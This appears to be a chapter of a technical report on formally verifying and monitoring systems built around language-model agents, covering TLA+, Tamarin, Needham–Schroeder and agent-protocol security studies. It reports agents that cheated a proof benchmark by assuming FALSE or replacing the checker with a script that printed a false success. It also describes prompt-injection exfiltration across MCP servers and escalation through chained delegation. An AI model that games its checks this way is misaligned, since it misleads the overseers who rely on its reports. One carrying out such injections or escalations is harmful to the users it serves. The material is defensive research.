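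One successful proof, for Raft, follows the same pattern as the queue. Raft is a protocol by which a group of servers elects a leader, and the rule is that no two servers lead in the same term. This rule isn't inductive, because it doesn't mention the votes that make a server leader. GPT-6 Astra strengthened it by treating every vote as a ballot, whether in an unsent message, a delivered message or a candidate's collection. The model then proved that a voter's ballots in one term all name the same candidate. Each leader needs a majority, and any two majorities share at least one voter, so no two servers can lead in the same term.

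Most failures occurred because the agent did not find or finish such an argument. Cheng and colleagues classified 1,455 of the failed attempts as incomplete proofs. In another 537, the agent handed the whole property to an automatic prover without breaking it down.

In one of the incomplete proofs, GPT-6 Astra relied on the wrong kind of test. The property concerned a database method that should make simultaneous transactions behave as if they had run one after another. The agent wrote an invariant and proved that it held at the start and implied the property. It then simulated runs from Init with TLC and found no violation of the invariant. But TLAPS could not verify that every step preserves the invariant, so the proof failed. The simulations could not have established preservation, because they visited only reachable states, and only a sample of those. The failure doesn't show that the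 invariant was wrong, because the agent had given the entire step to an automatic solver as one large problem, and a correct claim can be too hard to prove that way.

Some agents tried to cheat. One added the assumption FALSE, from which any statement follows. Another cited a supporting result without including its proof, and a third replaced the proof checker with a script that printed "All 214 obligations proved". The benchmark therefore keeps the specification read-only, requires proofs of all supporting results, and repeats the final check in a clean environment. With these precautions, readers don't have to trust the agent that wrote the proof, but they still have to trust the checker and read the statement it checked.

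### Messages as formulas and an attacker who controls the network

In TLA+, the modeler has to describe any attacker, but provers for security protocols have an attacker model built in. The best known of these provers are Tamarin and ProVerif. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (Cosler, Cremers and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have used such tools to verify TLS 1.3, which protects web traffic, as well as 5G and the Signal messenger.

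These tools represent a message as a symbolic term, a formula that shows how someone built the message, and not as a string of bits. For example, aenc(m, pk(sk)) stands for the message m encrypted with the public key that belongs to the secret key sk. A single equation describes decryption:

adec(aenc(m, pk(sk)), sk) = m.

No other equation recovers m, so in the model nobody can read the message without sk.

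The standard attacker bears the names of Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. A Dolev–Yao attacker controls the whole network and can read, block, change and invent messages, but cannot break encryption. Paulson (1998), in *The Inductive Approach to Verifying Cryptographic Protocols*, defines this with two operations on H, the set of all messages sent so far together with the attacker's initial knowledge:

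- analz(H) contains everything the attacker can extract from H by taking messages apart and decrypting them with keys it has or can extract.
- synth(H) contains everything the attacker can build from H by joining pieces, hashing them, encrypting them with keys in H, and adding public names.

At any moment, the attacker can send any message in synth(analz(H)). A value X is secret if X ∉ analz(H) in every trace, meaning that the attacker can never derive it. A monitor would need to know all of H to check this even for one trace.

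The proof assumes perfect encryption. Paulson (2022) explains in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that no protocol could be secure without good encryption, and that the purpose is to find attacks that bypass it. A proof of this kind therefore doesn't cover weak keys or a flawed cipher. The list of the attacker's powers also doesn't cover how a message's wording might mislead a language model.

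Tamarin proves secrecy by searching for a counterexample. It assumes that some run establishes a key the attacker knows, then searches for ways this could have happened. The attacker might have received the key in a message or decrypted something that contained it. Each possibility becomes a branch with its own conditions. If a branch leads to a consistent run, Tamarin has found an attack. If every branch ends in a contradiction, it has proved the property for any number of participants, sessions and messages.

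Without limits on these numbers, the problem is undecidable, meaning no program can always give the right answer in finite time. A Tamarin search may run forever without finding a proof or an attack. Users can then change the search order or add intermediate results, which play the same role as Queue ⊆ Approved. This work can take months for large protocols. Cosler and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the steps and found more proofs automatically than Tamarin's standard search. A bad choice can waste time but can't make Tamarin accept a false result, because Tamarin carries out each step and checks the final proof.

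ProVerif simplifies the protocol before searching, which usually makes it faster but means it may report an attack that the original protocol would not allow. In *A Sound Translation from Tamarin to ProVerif*, Morio, Ivanov and Künnemann (2026) translated 121 Tamarin models so that both tools could check them. Excluding models that use XOR, which the translation only approximates, both tools gave a definite answer for 238 properties and agreed on 237. The one disagreement was on a model that the translation had marked as incomplete. ProVerif was faster in 316 of 344 comparable cases. The tools' agreement can't reveal a mistake in the Tamarin models they share, just as agreement among the three monitoring engines can't reveal a mistake in the log they all read.

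Protocol provers can also check some requirements that compare runs. ProVerif can compare two versions of a protocol, such as one with Alice's identity and one with Bob's, and prove that the attacker can't tell them apart. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (Tudorache, Kurtev and van den Brand, 2026) surveyed 53 recent verification papers and counted 31 privacy properties, many of this kind. Authentication was the most common type of property, with 38.

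### An attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol

Authentication means that each party knows whom it is talking to. Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol for this in 1978. Once Alice and Bob know each other's public keys, the protocol takes three messages. Na and Nb are nonces, random numbers that Alice and Bob choose for this session.

1. Alice sends Bob Na and her name, encrypted with Bob's key.
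2. Bob sends Alice Na and Nb, encrypted with Alice's key.
3. Alice sends Bob Nb, encrypted with Bob's key.

Only Bob can read message 1, so when Na comes back, Alice concludes that Bob has answered. Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice when Nb comes back, because only Alice can read message 2. According to an early formal analysis of the protocol, only Alice and Bob would know the nonces.

Lowe's *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* showed, 17 years after the protocol appeared, that Bob's conclusion is wrong. The attacker, Mallory, is an ordinary user of the network with her own key. The attack begins when Alice chooses to contact her.

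| Step | Message | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to Mallory: Na and "Alice", encrypted for Mallory | Mallory learns Na |
| 2 | Mallory to Bob, posing as Alice: Na and "Alice", encrypted for Bob | Bob believes that Alice has contacted him |
| 3 | Bob to Alice, intercepted by Mallory: Na and Nb, encrypted for Alice | Mallory can't read it |
| 4 | Mallory to Alice: the same encrypted message | Alice finds Na and takes it for Mallory's answer |
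| 5 | Alice to Mallory: Nb, encrypted for Mallory | Mallory learns Nb |
| 6 | Mallory to Bob, posing as Alice: Nb, encrypted for Bob | Bob accepts Mallory as Alice |

Mallory gets Alice to decrypt Bob's message for her, so she doesn't need to break any encryption, and Alice follows the protocol correctly throughout. When a firm's buying agent contacts a dishonest supplier's agent, the supplier's agent could try the same thing, using the buying agent's answers to pose as that agent elsewhere.

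Lowe found the attack with a model checker called FDR. The model had one Alice, one Bob and an intruder who could intercept, replay and invent messages. The specification required that Bob accept a session with Alice only if Alice had started one with Bob. FDR returned a run that broke this rule. It found no violation of the corresponding rule that protects Alice.

Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to message 2. In step 4 of the attack, Alice then finds "Bob" where she expects "Mallory", and stops. The model checker FDR found no attack on the new version, but it had checked only one session for each party. Lowe therefore proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one, which extended the result to any number of users and sessions.

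Paulson analyzed both versions by induction in Isabelle, with no limit on the number of sessions. The proof has to show that the secret stays secret for each way of extending a trace by one event. The proof for Alice's nonce succeeded. For Bob's nonce in the original protocol, Isabelle could not rule out one case, in which Alice has started a session with a dishonest user, has received Na and Nb, and is about to send Nb back to that user. A failed case can mean that the invariant is too weak, as in the queue example, but this one describes the attack, which can really happen. In the repaired protocol, Bob's name in message 2 contradicts the assumption that Alice is talking to somebody else, so the case disappears.

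Both analyses found the flaw because their attacker could also be a legitimate user. If a model allows Alice to contact only honest users with uncompromised keys, Bob's nonce stays secret, and a prover would correctly prove it, but the result would not apply to a network where Mallory has an account.

The proof of the repaired protocol has conditions too. It assumes that an attacker can't cut an encrypted message into smaller encrypted messages, but Lowe points out that some ways of encrypting long messages make this possible. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) later proved the repaired protocol secure with realistic rather than ideal encryption, provided the encryption meets standard security definitions.

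### What a monitor would have seen

Suppose a monitor had checked the original protocol in use. In honest sessions, the nonces match, the messages arrive in the right order, and Bob accepts Alice only when Alice has contacted him. Ten thousand such sessions would all pass, which by the 3/n rule would put the average failure rate below about 0.03%. But the attack works every time Alice contacts Mallory and Mallory carries it out.

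In an attacked run, the result depends on which logs the monitor can read.

| Step | Alice's log | Bob's log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | starts a session with Mallory, sends Na | |
| 2 | | receives Na, apparently from Alice |
| 3 | | sends Na and Nb to Alice |
| 4 | receives Na and Nb, apparently from Mallory | |
| 5 | sends Nb to Mallory | |
| 6 | | receives Nb, accepts the session with Alice |

Bob's log looks exactly like the log of an honest session with Alice. A monitor that reads only this log can't detect the attack, because any rule that flagged it would also flag an honest session with the same entries. A monitor that reads only Alice's log can't detect it either. That log shows a normal session with Mallory, and since nonces are random, nothing in it reveals that Bob chose Nb.

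With both logs, the monitor can check a rule of the same form as "no payment before approval":

accepts(Bob, Alice) → once starts(Alice, Bob).

At step 6, Bob accepts a session with Alice, but Alice's log contains only a session with Mallory. The monitor can report a violation, and a gate could delay Bob's acceptance until it had checked Alice's log for a matching entry. This requires logs that record whom each party believes it is talking to, and a way to collect them without interference from Mallory.

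Even a monitor with both logs can detect the attack only when someone carries it out, which in a simulation would require one participant to combine two sessions in the right order. FDR tries every order the model allows, and Lowe reports that such checks typically took less than two minutes on the computers of the time. But FDR would not detect the mistake if a programmer implemented the repaired protocol and forgot to make Alice compare the name in message 2, whereas a monitor with both logs would detect the resulting attack at step 6.

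## Proofs about systems that contain a language model

A proof needs a description of everything each part of the system might do. Engineers can write one for an ordinary program because they know its code, but nobody can write one for a language model, whose next message depends on billions of learned numbers and perhaps on text from an attacker. The proof therefore usually assumes that the language model may send any message at any time, and shows what the surrounding software guarantees whatever the model sends.

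### Any message at any time

In the payment model, the buying agent can already request any pair of payee and amount, but the payments agent is assumed to pay only pairs in both Requested and Approved. Nobody can guarantee that if the payments agent also runs on a language model, so an ordinary program between that agent and the bank has to make the check. The first two steps of the model stay the same. In the third, the payments agent can call "pay" with any pair. If the pair is in Approved, the program pays it and adds it to Paid. Otherwise nothing happens.

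Only this step adds to Paid, and it adds only members of Approved, which never shrinks. So Paid ⊆ Approved holds whatever the two agents write. The proof also covers any requests and calls that result from a hidden instruction in an invoice or a switch to a worse language model.

Other properties don't survive:

| Property | Does it hold for all possible messages? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The firm makes no unapproved payment | Yes | The program checks every call |
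| The buying agent requests only approved payments | No | It can request $1,200 in the first step |
| The firm pays only what the buying agent requested | No | The payments agent can call "pay" for an approved pair that nobody requested |
| The firm eventually pays every approved bill | No | Both agents can stay silent forever |

The developers can guarantee the third property by making the program check Requested as well, but no check can guarantee the second, because it concerns what the language model writes, not what happens afterwards.

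The proofs also cannot show that the agent requests the payment the user wanted. Suppose the user approves $120 for Alder Paper and $300 for Birch Printing, but tells the agent not to pay Birch until the goods arrive. The agent requests the Birch payment immediately, and the program pays it because that payee and amount are in Approved. A more detailed rule could require delivery first, but some decisions will always be left to the agent, since otherwise there would be no reason to use one. Developers can only measure how often the agent makes those decisions correctly.

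Dongol (2026) points out in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that a monitor that refuses every call is trivially secure, so a system can be proved secure and still be useless. Developers therefore have to check separately that the agent can still complete its task.

### Attacks that no language model would carry out

One objection to this kind of model is that it allows absurd behavior. An unrestricted agent may guess a 40-digit password on the first attempt, or send exactly the 12 messages that exploit an obscure bug. A model checker would report these as attacks, and the developers might remove a useful feature to prevent something that would never happen.

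For rules about single runs, the extra behavior can't make a proof wrong. If M contains every run of the real system and some impossible ones besides, then

real runs ⊆ runs of M ⊆ P,

so the real runs satisfy the property P. A narrower model would need evidence that the language model never sends the excluded messages. Such evidence is hard to get, because attackers search for exactly the text that produces unusual messages, and developers keep replacing the language model. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks adapted to the defense got past twelve recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

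A modeler can, however, exclude the password if the software never gives it to the language model, just as a Dolev–Yao attacker cannot use a key it has not obtained. This restriction depends on what data ordinary code passes to the language model, not on how the model tends to behave.

The reply works for proofs but not for counterexamples. A counterexample shows that the software would not stop a certain sequence of messages, but developers need experiments to find out whether a real language model would ever send that sequence.

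Researchers make different assumptions about the untrusted language model. *Agentao* (2026) treats it as unreliable and open to manipulation but not malicious. *LACUNA* (2026) treats it as potentially "byzantine", meaning that it may behave in any way, and offers guarantees that hold whether or not the model is honest. The choice of assumption matters when a proof excludes some behavior, but it makes no difference for the payment rule, since a confused agent and a hostile one can both request $1,200.

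Dongol's proofs, which the prover Isabelle has checked, don't cover every way a language model could behave. They apply only to a single agent that follows a plan fixed before it reads any untrusted text. The attacker chooses which text the language model treats as an instruction and when the model obeys it. An obeyed instruction may use anything in the agent's memory, including secrets. But the schedule for obeying is fixed in advance, so the theorems don't cover a model that decides whether to obey after reading a secret or after the monitor has refused a call.

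Within these limits, Dongol proves that a simple defense works. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. If each injection makes only one call, the attacker then learns from the content and order of the agent's messages only what they could have learned from an agent that ignores injected instructions. Full noninterference would again be too strict, because a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal something about the calendar.

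Allowing the model any behavior in a proof also helps expose weak rules. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply to an email, and the approval permits the next message whatever it contains. An injected instruction causes the model to send private data under that approval, and the monitor then blocks the reply the user wanted. The payment system would have the same fault if the user approved "the next payment" instead of $120 for Alder Paper. Requiring the message to match the approved reply exactly stops the theft but leaves a small leak. If the private data happens to equal the approved reply, the injected message still passes and the reply goes out one step early, which an attacker can detect by measuring the timing.

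Some proofs hold for any message the model sends but assume that the system interprets the message correctly. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves by induction that no sequence of actions from a hostile language model reaches an unsafe state. A solver checks each proposed action as a logical formula, and the proof assumes that the formula correctly represents the action. If the formula contains a payment of $120 but the call to the bank sends $1,200, the firm loses money even though the theorem is still true. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reduces this problem by defining a small programming language for agents and proving its information-flow guarantee for every program in that language, including agents that write and run code. The prover Lean checks the proof, and the theorems apply directly to the interpreter that calls the language model.

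### Five agent protocols as mathematical models

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, used models of this kind to look for faults in published protocols. Their tool, AgentThread, covers MCP, A2A and three others: the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which identifies agents across networks; the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP); and the Agent Client Protocol (ACP-Client), which connects coding agents to editors. It works in five steps:

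1. The researchers collect the specifications, schemas, documentation and reference code by hand.
2. Partly automated software extracts the clauses that affect security. It records who has to do what, and whether the text says "must", "should", "may" or nothing.
3. A compiler turns the accepted records into a TLA+ model. If a clause has two possible readings, the model allows both.
4. The model checker TLC tests each security rule separately and returns a run that breaks it, if it finds one.
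5. Where possible, an adapter written for each protocol replays that run on the real software development kit (SDK).

The attacker in AgentThread has the powers of a Dolev–Yao attacker. It can also put instructions into web pages, tool results and messages from other agents, exaggerate what a tool or agent is entitled to do, and pass on authority it should not. AgentThread assumes that hostile text can affect later tool calls once it reaches the language model, and doesn't predict whether the language model will obey an injected instruction.

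Zheng and colleagues applied eleven checks to each protocol. Ten of the 55 combinations of check and protocol did not apply or were not part of the study, and 35 of the other 45 failed.

| Protocol | Applicable checks | Failed | Failures confirmed on real software |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| A2A | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| ANP | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| ACP | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| ACP-Client | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 45 | 35 | 12 |

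The number of confirmed failures is uncertain, because another table in the same paper, which summarizes the software tests, lists 20, including six for ACP-Client and two for ANP. TLC found only 24 violated rules in the five single-protocol models, so some of the 35 findings must share a counterexample or rest on the wording of the specification alone.

The study includes 80 implementation tests: 64 on the protocols' SDKs, nine on combinations of protocols and seven on official MCP servers. Some run the software, while others inspect its source code to show that it has no means of enforcing a rule. In one of the clearest results, five hostile texts passed through the MCP SDK unchanged, although the specification requires servers to sanitize tool outputs. This shows that the text reaches the language model, but not whether the model follows the instructions in it. It's also hard to say what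 would count as meeting the sanitization requirement, since nobody has precisely defined when an English sentence contains no possible instructions.

### Broken rules, missing rules and modeling errors

The 35 findings are not 35 violations of the protocols. Zheng and colleagues label each check by what the specification says about it:

| Label | What the specification says | What a failed check means |
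|---|---|---|
| Spec-mandated | "must" | The protocol's own requirement is broken |
| Spec-recommended | "should", or best-practice advice | The protection is only a recommendation |
| Framework hardening | nothing | The researchers think a requirement is missing |
| Layer completeness | nothing about a whole area | A part of the design is missing |

The sanitizing rule is an example of the first label. For the second, TLC found a run in which an MCP session closes but its credential remains valid. The run involves no attacker, and MCP only recommends limits on how long credentials last. This finding applies to the November 2025 version of MCP. The July 2026 version has no sessions, so developers would need to state the rule differently.

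A separate set of labels describes where the fault lies. "Spec-Fail" means the specification allows the bad run, "Impl-Fail" means the specification forbids it but the software allows it, and "Both-Fail" means both allow it. Two more labels cover doubtful results. "Model-Fail" means the researchers' model added behavior the protocol doesn't have, and "Ambiguity-Fail" means the text doesn't settle what should happen. These two are important because a model checker reports both protocol flaws and modeling mistakes as counterexamples, without distinguishing between them.

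Zheng and colleagues apply the labels slightly inconsistently. They class the sanitizing failure as a fault in both the specification and the software, but by their definitions it should be an Impl-Fail, because the specification already contains the requirement.

All the models are small. TLC explored runs of up to 12 operations, with three sessions, three tools and eight messages for MCP, and four agents, three capabilities and eight messages for A2A. The small sizes hardly matter for a failed check, because a run with three agents that breaks a rule is also possible in a system with 300. But the ten passed checks cover only those sizes, so an attack that needs a fifth agent or a thirteenth operation could remain.

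### A permission passed on twice

One of the A2A counterexamples concerns delegation, in which an agent lets another agent use one of its abilities. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, an earlier version of this work from March 2026, wrote the rule as follows:

for all agents a ≠ b: delegation[a][b] ⊆ original_caps[a].

An agent may delegate only abilities it had at the start. Suppose a finance agent starts with "read" and "pay", a buying agent with only "read", and a search agent with nothing.

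| Step | Delegations so far | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | Yes |
| The finance agent delegates "pay" to the buying agent | finance → buying: pay | Yes, the finance agent started with "pay" |
| The attacker makes the buying agent delegate "pay" to the search agent | also buying → search: pay | No, the buying agent started with only "read" |

The search agent can now make payments, even though it never dealt with the finance agent. Zheng and colleagues classify this as a missing requirement because the A2A specification sets no limits on delegation.

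The counterexample depends heavily on how the researchers formulated their rule. They describe it as preventing agents from expanding their authority, but the search agent receives only what the buying agent held at that moment. Ghosh's rule for PCM, that a new permission may allow only what the old one allowed, could accept the same step. So could the rule that Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) use in *L3M*, an agent runtime from Amazon. They proved in Lean that a new agent's permissions never exceed those of the agent that created it, whatever text the language model has read. The step would violate both rules if the buying agent could pay up to $200 and gave the search agent permission to pay $2,000.

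The right rule depends on what the finance agent intended. If it expected the buying agent to hand work to others, Zheng and Zhang's rule raises a false alarm. If it trusted only the buying agent, the other two rules miss a real problem unless the permission forbids passing it on.

### Failures between protocols

Two protocols that each work as designed can be unsafe together. Zheng and colleagues describe an attack, first shown by the security company Snyk, that uses two MCP servers, one that fetches web pages and one that reads files. A user asks the agent to summarize a page that contains a hidden instruction. The agent follows the instruction, reading a private file through the second server and sending its contents to the attacker through the first. Both servers carry out the agent's requests correctly, but each processes only part of the attack.

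AgentThread looks for such failures by joining two protocol models and adding steps for the bridge, the software that carries information between them. Zheng and colleagues built eight combined models and checked 43 security rules, which they call composition obligations. Thirty failed, and the share that failed ranged from two of four for linked A2A networks to seven of nine for MCP with A2A. In one MCP–A2A run, hostile text from an MCP tool reaches the bridge, the bridge gives an A2A agent more authority than the original grant allowed, and neither protocol's log records the whole sequence.

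These 30 failures are weaker evidence than the single-protocol ones. Neither specification defines the bridge, so the researchers had to decide what it does. A counterexample shows that the two specifications permit an unsafe bridge, but a careful developer may have built a safe one. The software tests cover only two of the eight combinations. The researchers also chose the rules, so 30 of 43 does not estimate how many real systems are unsafe. The result is most useful as a list of checks for whoever writes the bridge, because Zheng and colleagues found no protocol that makes anyone responsible for those checks.

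*AgentRFC* had reported 33 specification-level violations, 42 tests and 20 failures in five combined models. The later study's numbers are higher, but the researchers changed what they examined, so the increase isn't evidence that the protocols got worse. For example, "ANP" in *AgentRFC* is the Agent Negotiation Protocol, the least complete of the protocols, while "ANP" in the later study is the Agent Network Protocol, which has the strongest built-in security.

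### How to read a claim of verification

Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, proves that certain errors can't happen, and is unusually open about what each result covers. S-Bus is a server through which agents share documents. Suppose one agent reads version 3 of a database design and starts writing code for it, while another agent changes the design to version 4. When the first agent submits its code, the server checks its log, finds that the agent read version 3, and rejects the submission. The agent has to read the new design and try again.

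A reader who learns only that S-Bus is "formally verified" might assume that one proof covers the whole system. In fact there are several results:

| Method | What it covers | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| TLA+ Proof System | Two theorems, for any number of agents | One axiom without a proof |
| TLC | 20,763,484 states with three agents, 2,811,301 in a reduced version with four | Larger systems |
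| TLC, several servers | 247,249 states with three servers and two agents | Larger systems, and the details of how servers copy data |
| Dafny (a language with a built-in prover) | Nine supporting results about the algorithm | Any proved link to the running program |
| Tests of the running program | No corrupted documents in 427,308 conflicts | Untested situations |

The first theorem is that the log never contains a version newer than the current one. The second is that the server accepts a submission only if every other document in the agent's log is still at the version the agent read. The second follows almost directly from the model, because the submission step includes the same condition, just as the payment step includes "pay only if approved". Its practical value depends on whether the real program, which Khan wrote in Rust, makes the same check, and Khan tested this but did not prove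 it.

Both theorems depend on an axiom that Khan could not derive:

if f has domain S and f[x] ∈ T for every x in S, then f ∈ [S → T].

Here [S → T] is the set of functions from S to T. Khan calls the axiom foundational and believes it is true, but as written it probably lacks the condition that f is a function. TLA+ requires this condition and doesn't specify the "domain" of anything else, which may be why the prover could not derive the axiom. Adding the condition should make the axiom provable, and the proof would then have to show that the server's tables are functions. This is unlikely to change the result, but until someone does it, the accurate description is "proved for any number of agents, assuming one axiom".

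The tests produced 427,308 conflicts without corruption, which by the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.0007% on the rate of corruption per conflict. But these conflicts come from three systems, S-Bus and two versions built on standard databases, so the limit for S-Bus alone is higher.

Agents in S-Bus may write anything in the documents, but Khan assumes that they never submit false version numbers or false lists of what they have read. A manipulated agent could do both. The theorems also apply only to reads that pass through the server. In Khan's main experiment, an agent got 26.1% of the documents it relied on at a given step through such reads, and the rest from its conversation history. The server keeps a record of earlier reads, so coverage over a whole session is higher, but Khan still puts it below 70%.

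A document without version conflicts can still contradict itself. When several agents wrote in the same document, a language model judge found contradictions in every trial with the check on and in 85.6% with it off. The check preserved every agent's contribution, including contradictory ones. Khan therefore recommends S-Bus only when each agent has its own document.

### What the NIST proof shows

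In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every hostile prompt. The theorem itself is much narrower than that. According to the announcement, the proof supports moving to a security model of continuous monitoring and updates. This would be a strong argument for monitors over proofs if the theorem were as broad as announced.

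The proof is in Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, which a journal published in May 2026. It adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the prompt x. Vassilev considers the statement "K(x) > n", where x is a prompt that the policy blocks, and argues as follows:

1. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and infinitely many blocked prompts. So K(x) > n is true for infinitely many of them.
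2. Suppose a checker could prove K(x) > n for one of these prompts. Then a program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a case, and output that prompt.
3. This program consists of some fixed code and the number n. If the fixed code takes 1,000 bits and n is 2,000, the program has about 1,011 bits.
4. It would therefore output, with about 1,011 bits, a prompt that no program of 2,000 bits or fewer can output. That is impossible, so the checker can't prove the statement for any blocked prompt.

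The theorem is thus about proving that a prompt x has no short description. A guardrail can block the prompt without proving this. The proof also takes x from the prompts that the policy already blocks, so it can't show that x gets through. The theorem therefore doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion, which NIST repeats, that some prompts will evade any policy. Taken literally, that conclusion is false, because a guardrail that blocks every prompt is finite and nobody can evade it. A meaningful theorem would also have to require the guardrail to let harmless prompts through, which Vassilev's doesn't.

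The argument for continuous monitoring has a further problem, because Vassilev's definition of guardrails includes monitoring, anomaly detection and audit logs. If the theorem did show that all guardrails fail, it would show that monitoring fails too. Updating the rules would not help either, since each update produces another finite set. Vassilev's separate, practical argument for updating is that a prompt that worked against the old rules may not work against the new ones.

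That argument is reasonable, and so is NIST's advice to search for new attacks, update the defenses and prepare to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The support for it comes from experience, including a large public competition, cited by Vassilev, in which nearly every agent eventually broke its rules, although only a few percent of attacks succeeded. The theorem adds nothing to this evidence, and it doesn't conflict with the payment proof, which doesn't depend on recognizing hostile prompts and holds even if all of them succeed.

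Some agents write programs, and a gatekeeper has to decide from the code whether each may run. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no gatekeeper can eventually confirm every safe program without ever confirming an unsafe one. A program could simulate some other computation and make a forbidden payment only if that computation ends, so the program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. A gatekeeper that could do this could therefore identify, without error, every computation that runs forever, which Turing's work on the halting problem rules out.

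The limit applies only to confirming that programs are safe. If a program does make a forbidden payment, anyone can confirm this by running it long enough. No gatekeeper can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones, but it can still approve many safe programs, for instance by accepting only those of a simple form known to be safe.

The difficult programs are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Among 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and a test run of 128 steps caught all of them. But Pérez-Acle shows how to construct, for any gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program, a safe program that the gatekeeper will never approve. This program is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's own code.

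This theorem gives a reason to check actions at run time, because such a check doesn't have to predict what a program will do. In the payment system, an agent could submit a program whose future behavior nobody can determine, and the software in front of the bank would still only have to compare each attempted payment with the list of approved payments.

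## From a proved model to the running program

A proof about a model applies to a program only if the program behaves as the model describes. If the firm has proved that every payment made was approved (Paid ⊆ Approved) and still loses money to a thief, the fault could lie in the specification, the model or the trusted base, and each has to be checked in a different way.

| Where the fault lies | Payment example | How the firm could find it |
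|---|---|---|
| The specification omits something that matters | The user approves $120 for Alder Paper, but a thief has changed the account number stored under that name. The rule compares only names and amounts, so the payment complies. | Someone compares the rule with what the firm actually wants |
| The model omits something the program does | When the approval list is offline, the program pays anyway. In the model, the list is always available. | A comparison of the program with the model, or a monitor for Paid ⊆ Approved |
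| The trusted base is faulty | The code looks up each payment correctly, but a bug in a standard library makes the lookup report a match that isn't there. | Tests of the library, or a monitor that doesn't use it |

Ordinary coding errors can make a program differ from its model. *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (Arquint, Kishor and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples from security software. A missing length check caused the Heartbleed bug, the development kit for the Matrix chat system left out a step of its protocol, and other programs ignored errors that their encryption library reported. Any of these errors can invalidate everything a prover has shown about the protocol.

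According to kirancodes.me, ten AI agents built the compression library lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that a tester ran it 105 million times and found no memory errors in the library's own code. The tests did find two bugs outside the part that the proofs cover, one of them in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs.

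### Code proved against the model

The strongest link between model and program is a second proof, which shows that every trace of the program is also a trace of the model. The two proofs together give

traces of the program ⊆ traces of the model ⊆ P,

so the program has the property P. Arquint, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Sound Verification of Security Protocols*, do this for protocols that researchers have already analyzed in Tamarin:

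1. Tamarin proves a property of the protocol's model, for example that a key stays secret.
2. A tool translates the model into one specification for each role, such as Alice's and Bob's. The specification sets out which messages the role may send at each point.
3. Developers annotate the code for each role, and a program verifier proves that the code performs only the network operations its specification allows.
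4. A general theorem guarantees that the verified programs, running in a network that the attacker controls, produce only traces of the model. Arquint and colleagues proved it once for nearly all Tamarin models, so developers don't have to repeat it.

Under the specifications, each call to the "send" function uses up a permission for that particular message, and the verifier rejects any code that might make the call without one. In the repaired Needham–Schroeder protocol, for instance, Alice would get permission to send message 3 only after receiving a message 2 that contains Bob's name. If the programmer forgot to compare the name, the verifier could not show that the code had permission, and the proof would fail.

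Tamarin models messages as symbolic terms, but a program sends bytes. The code proof therefore needs a function that maps each string of bytes to a term, and it has to show that the code builds and reads messages according to that mapping. The proof still assumes part of this, and it also assumes, as Tamarin does, that encryption is perfect.

One Tamarin proof can serve several programs because the specifications don't depend on a programming language. The tool produces specifications for Gobra, which verifies Go code, and VeriFast, which verifies Java. In the main case study, Arquint and colleagues verified part of the official Go version of WireGuard, a widely used program for private network connections. The verified part can still exchange keys with ordinary WireGuard software.

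The method carries properties of single traces, such as secrecy and authentication, over from the model to the program. It can't show that the program ever does anything, because a program that never sends a message also stays within its permissions.

Annotating code by hand takes expert work, and the proof holds only if it covers everything the program does. A forgotten line elsewhere that writes the key to a log file would invalidate the secrecy result. The 2025 paper addresses this with a method called Diodon, which divides the code into a small core that carries out the protocol and an application containing the rest. Developers prove the core by hand, as before. Automatic tools then check across the whole codebase that secrets never influence what the application sends, prints or stores, and that the application uses the core as the core's proof assumes.

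Arquint and colleagues applied Diodon to the Amazon Web Services Systems Manager Agent, a program of more than 100,000 lines that many of Amazon's customers use. The core was about 1% of the code, and its proof took less than three person-months. They proved that the keys for encrypted remote sessions stay secret, and that each session one side accepts corresponds to a distinct session that the other side took part in, which rules out replays. The proof assumes that the application has no data races (two threads using the same memory at once without coordination) and no operations whose effect the language leaves undefined.

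The payment firm could divide its system in the same way. It would prove the short program in front of the bank and use automatic analysis to show that no other code can reach the bank.

### Tests taken from the model

When proving the code would take too much work, developers can use the model to decide what to test. In the queue model from the section on proofs, a single pair of payee and amount has five reachable states and three possible operations, so 15 tests cover everything the model can do, including the cases in which the program must refuse. With six pairs there are 281,250 combinations of state and operation, which a computer can still try one by one. If the program responds as the model does every time, it matches the model at that size, but it could still go wrong with a seventh pair or during an event that the model doesn't include, such as the approval list going offline.

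*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) combines a model with tests. It specifies a program, ACP, that considers an agent's earlier actions when deciding whether the agent may act. This ACP is different from the Agent Communication Protocol that AgentThread covers. In one experiment, an agent made 500 transfer requests, each acceptable by itself. A checker without memory approved all of them. ACP approved two, began referring requests for review after three actions, and refused them after eleven.

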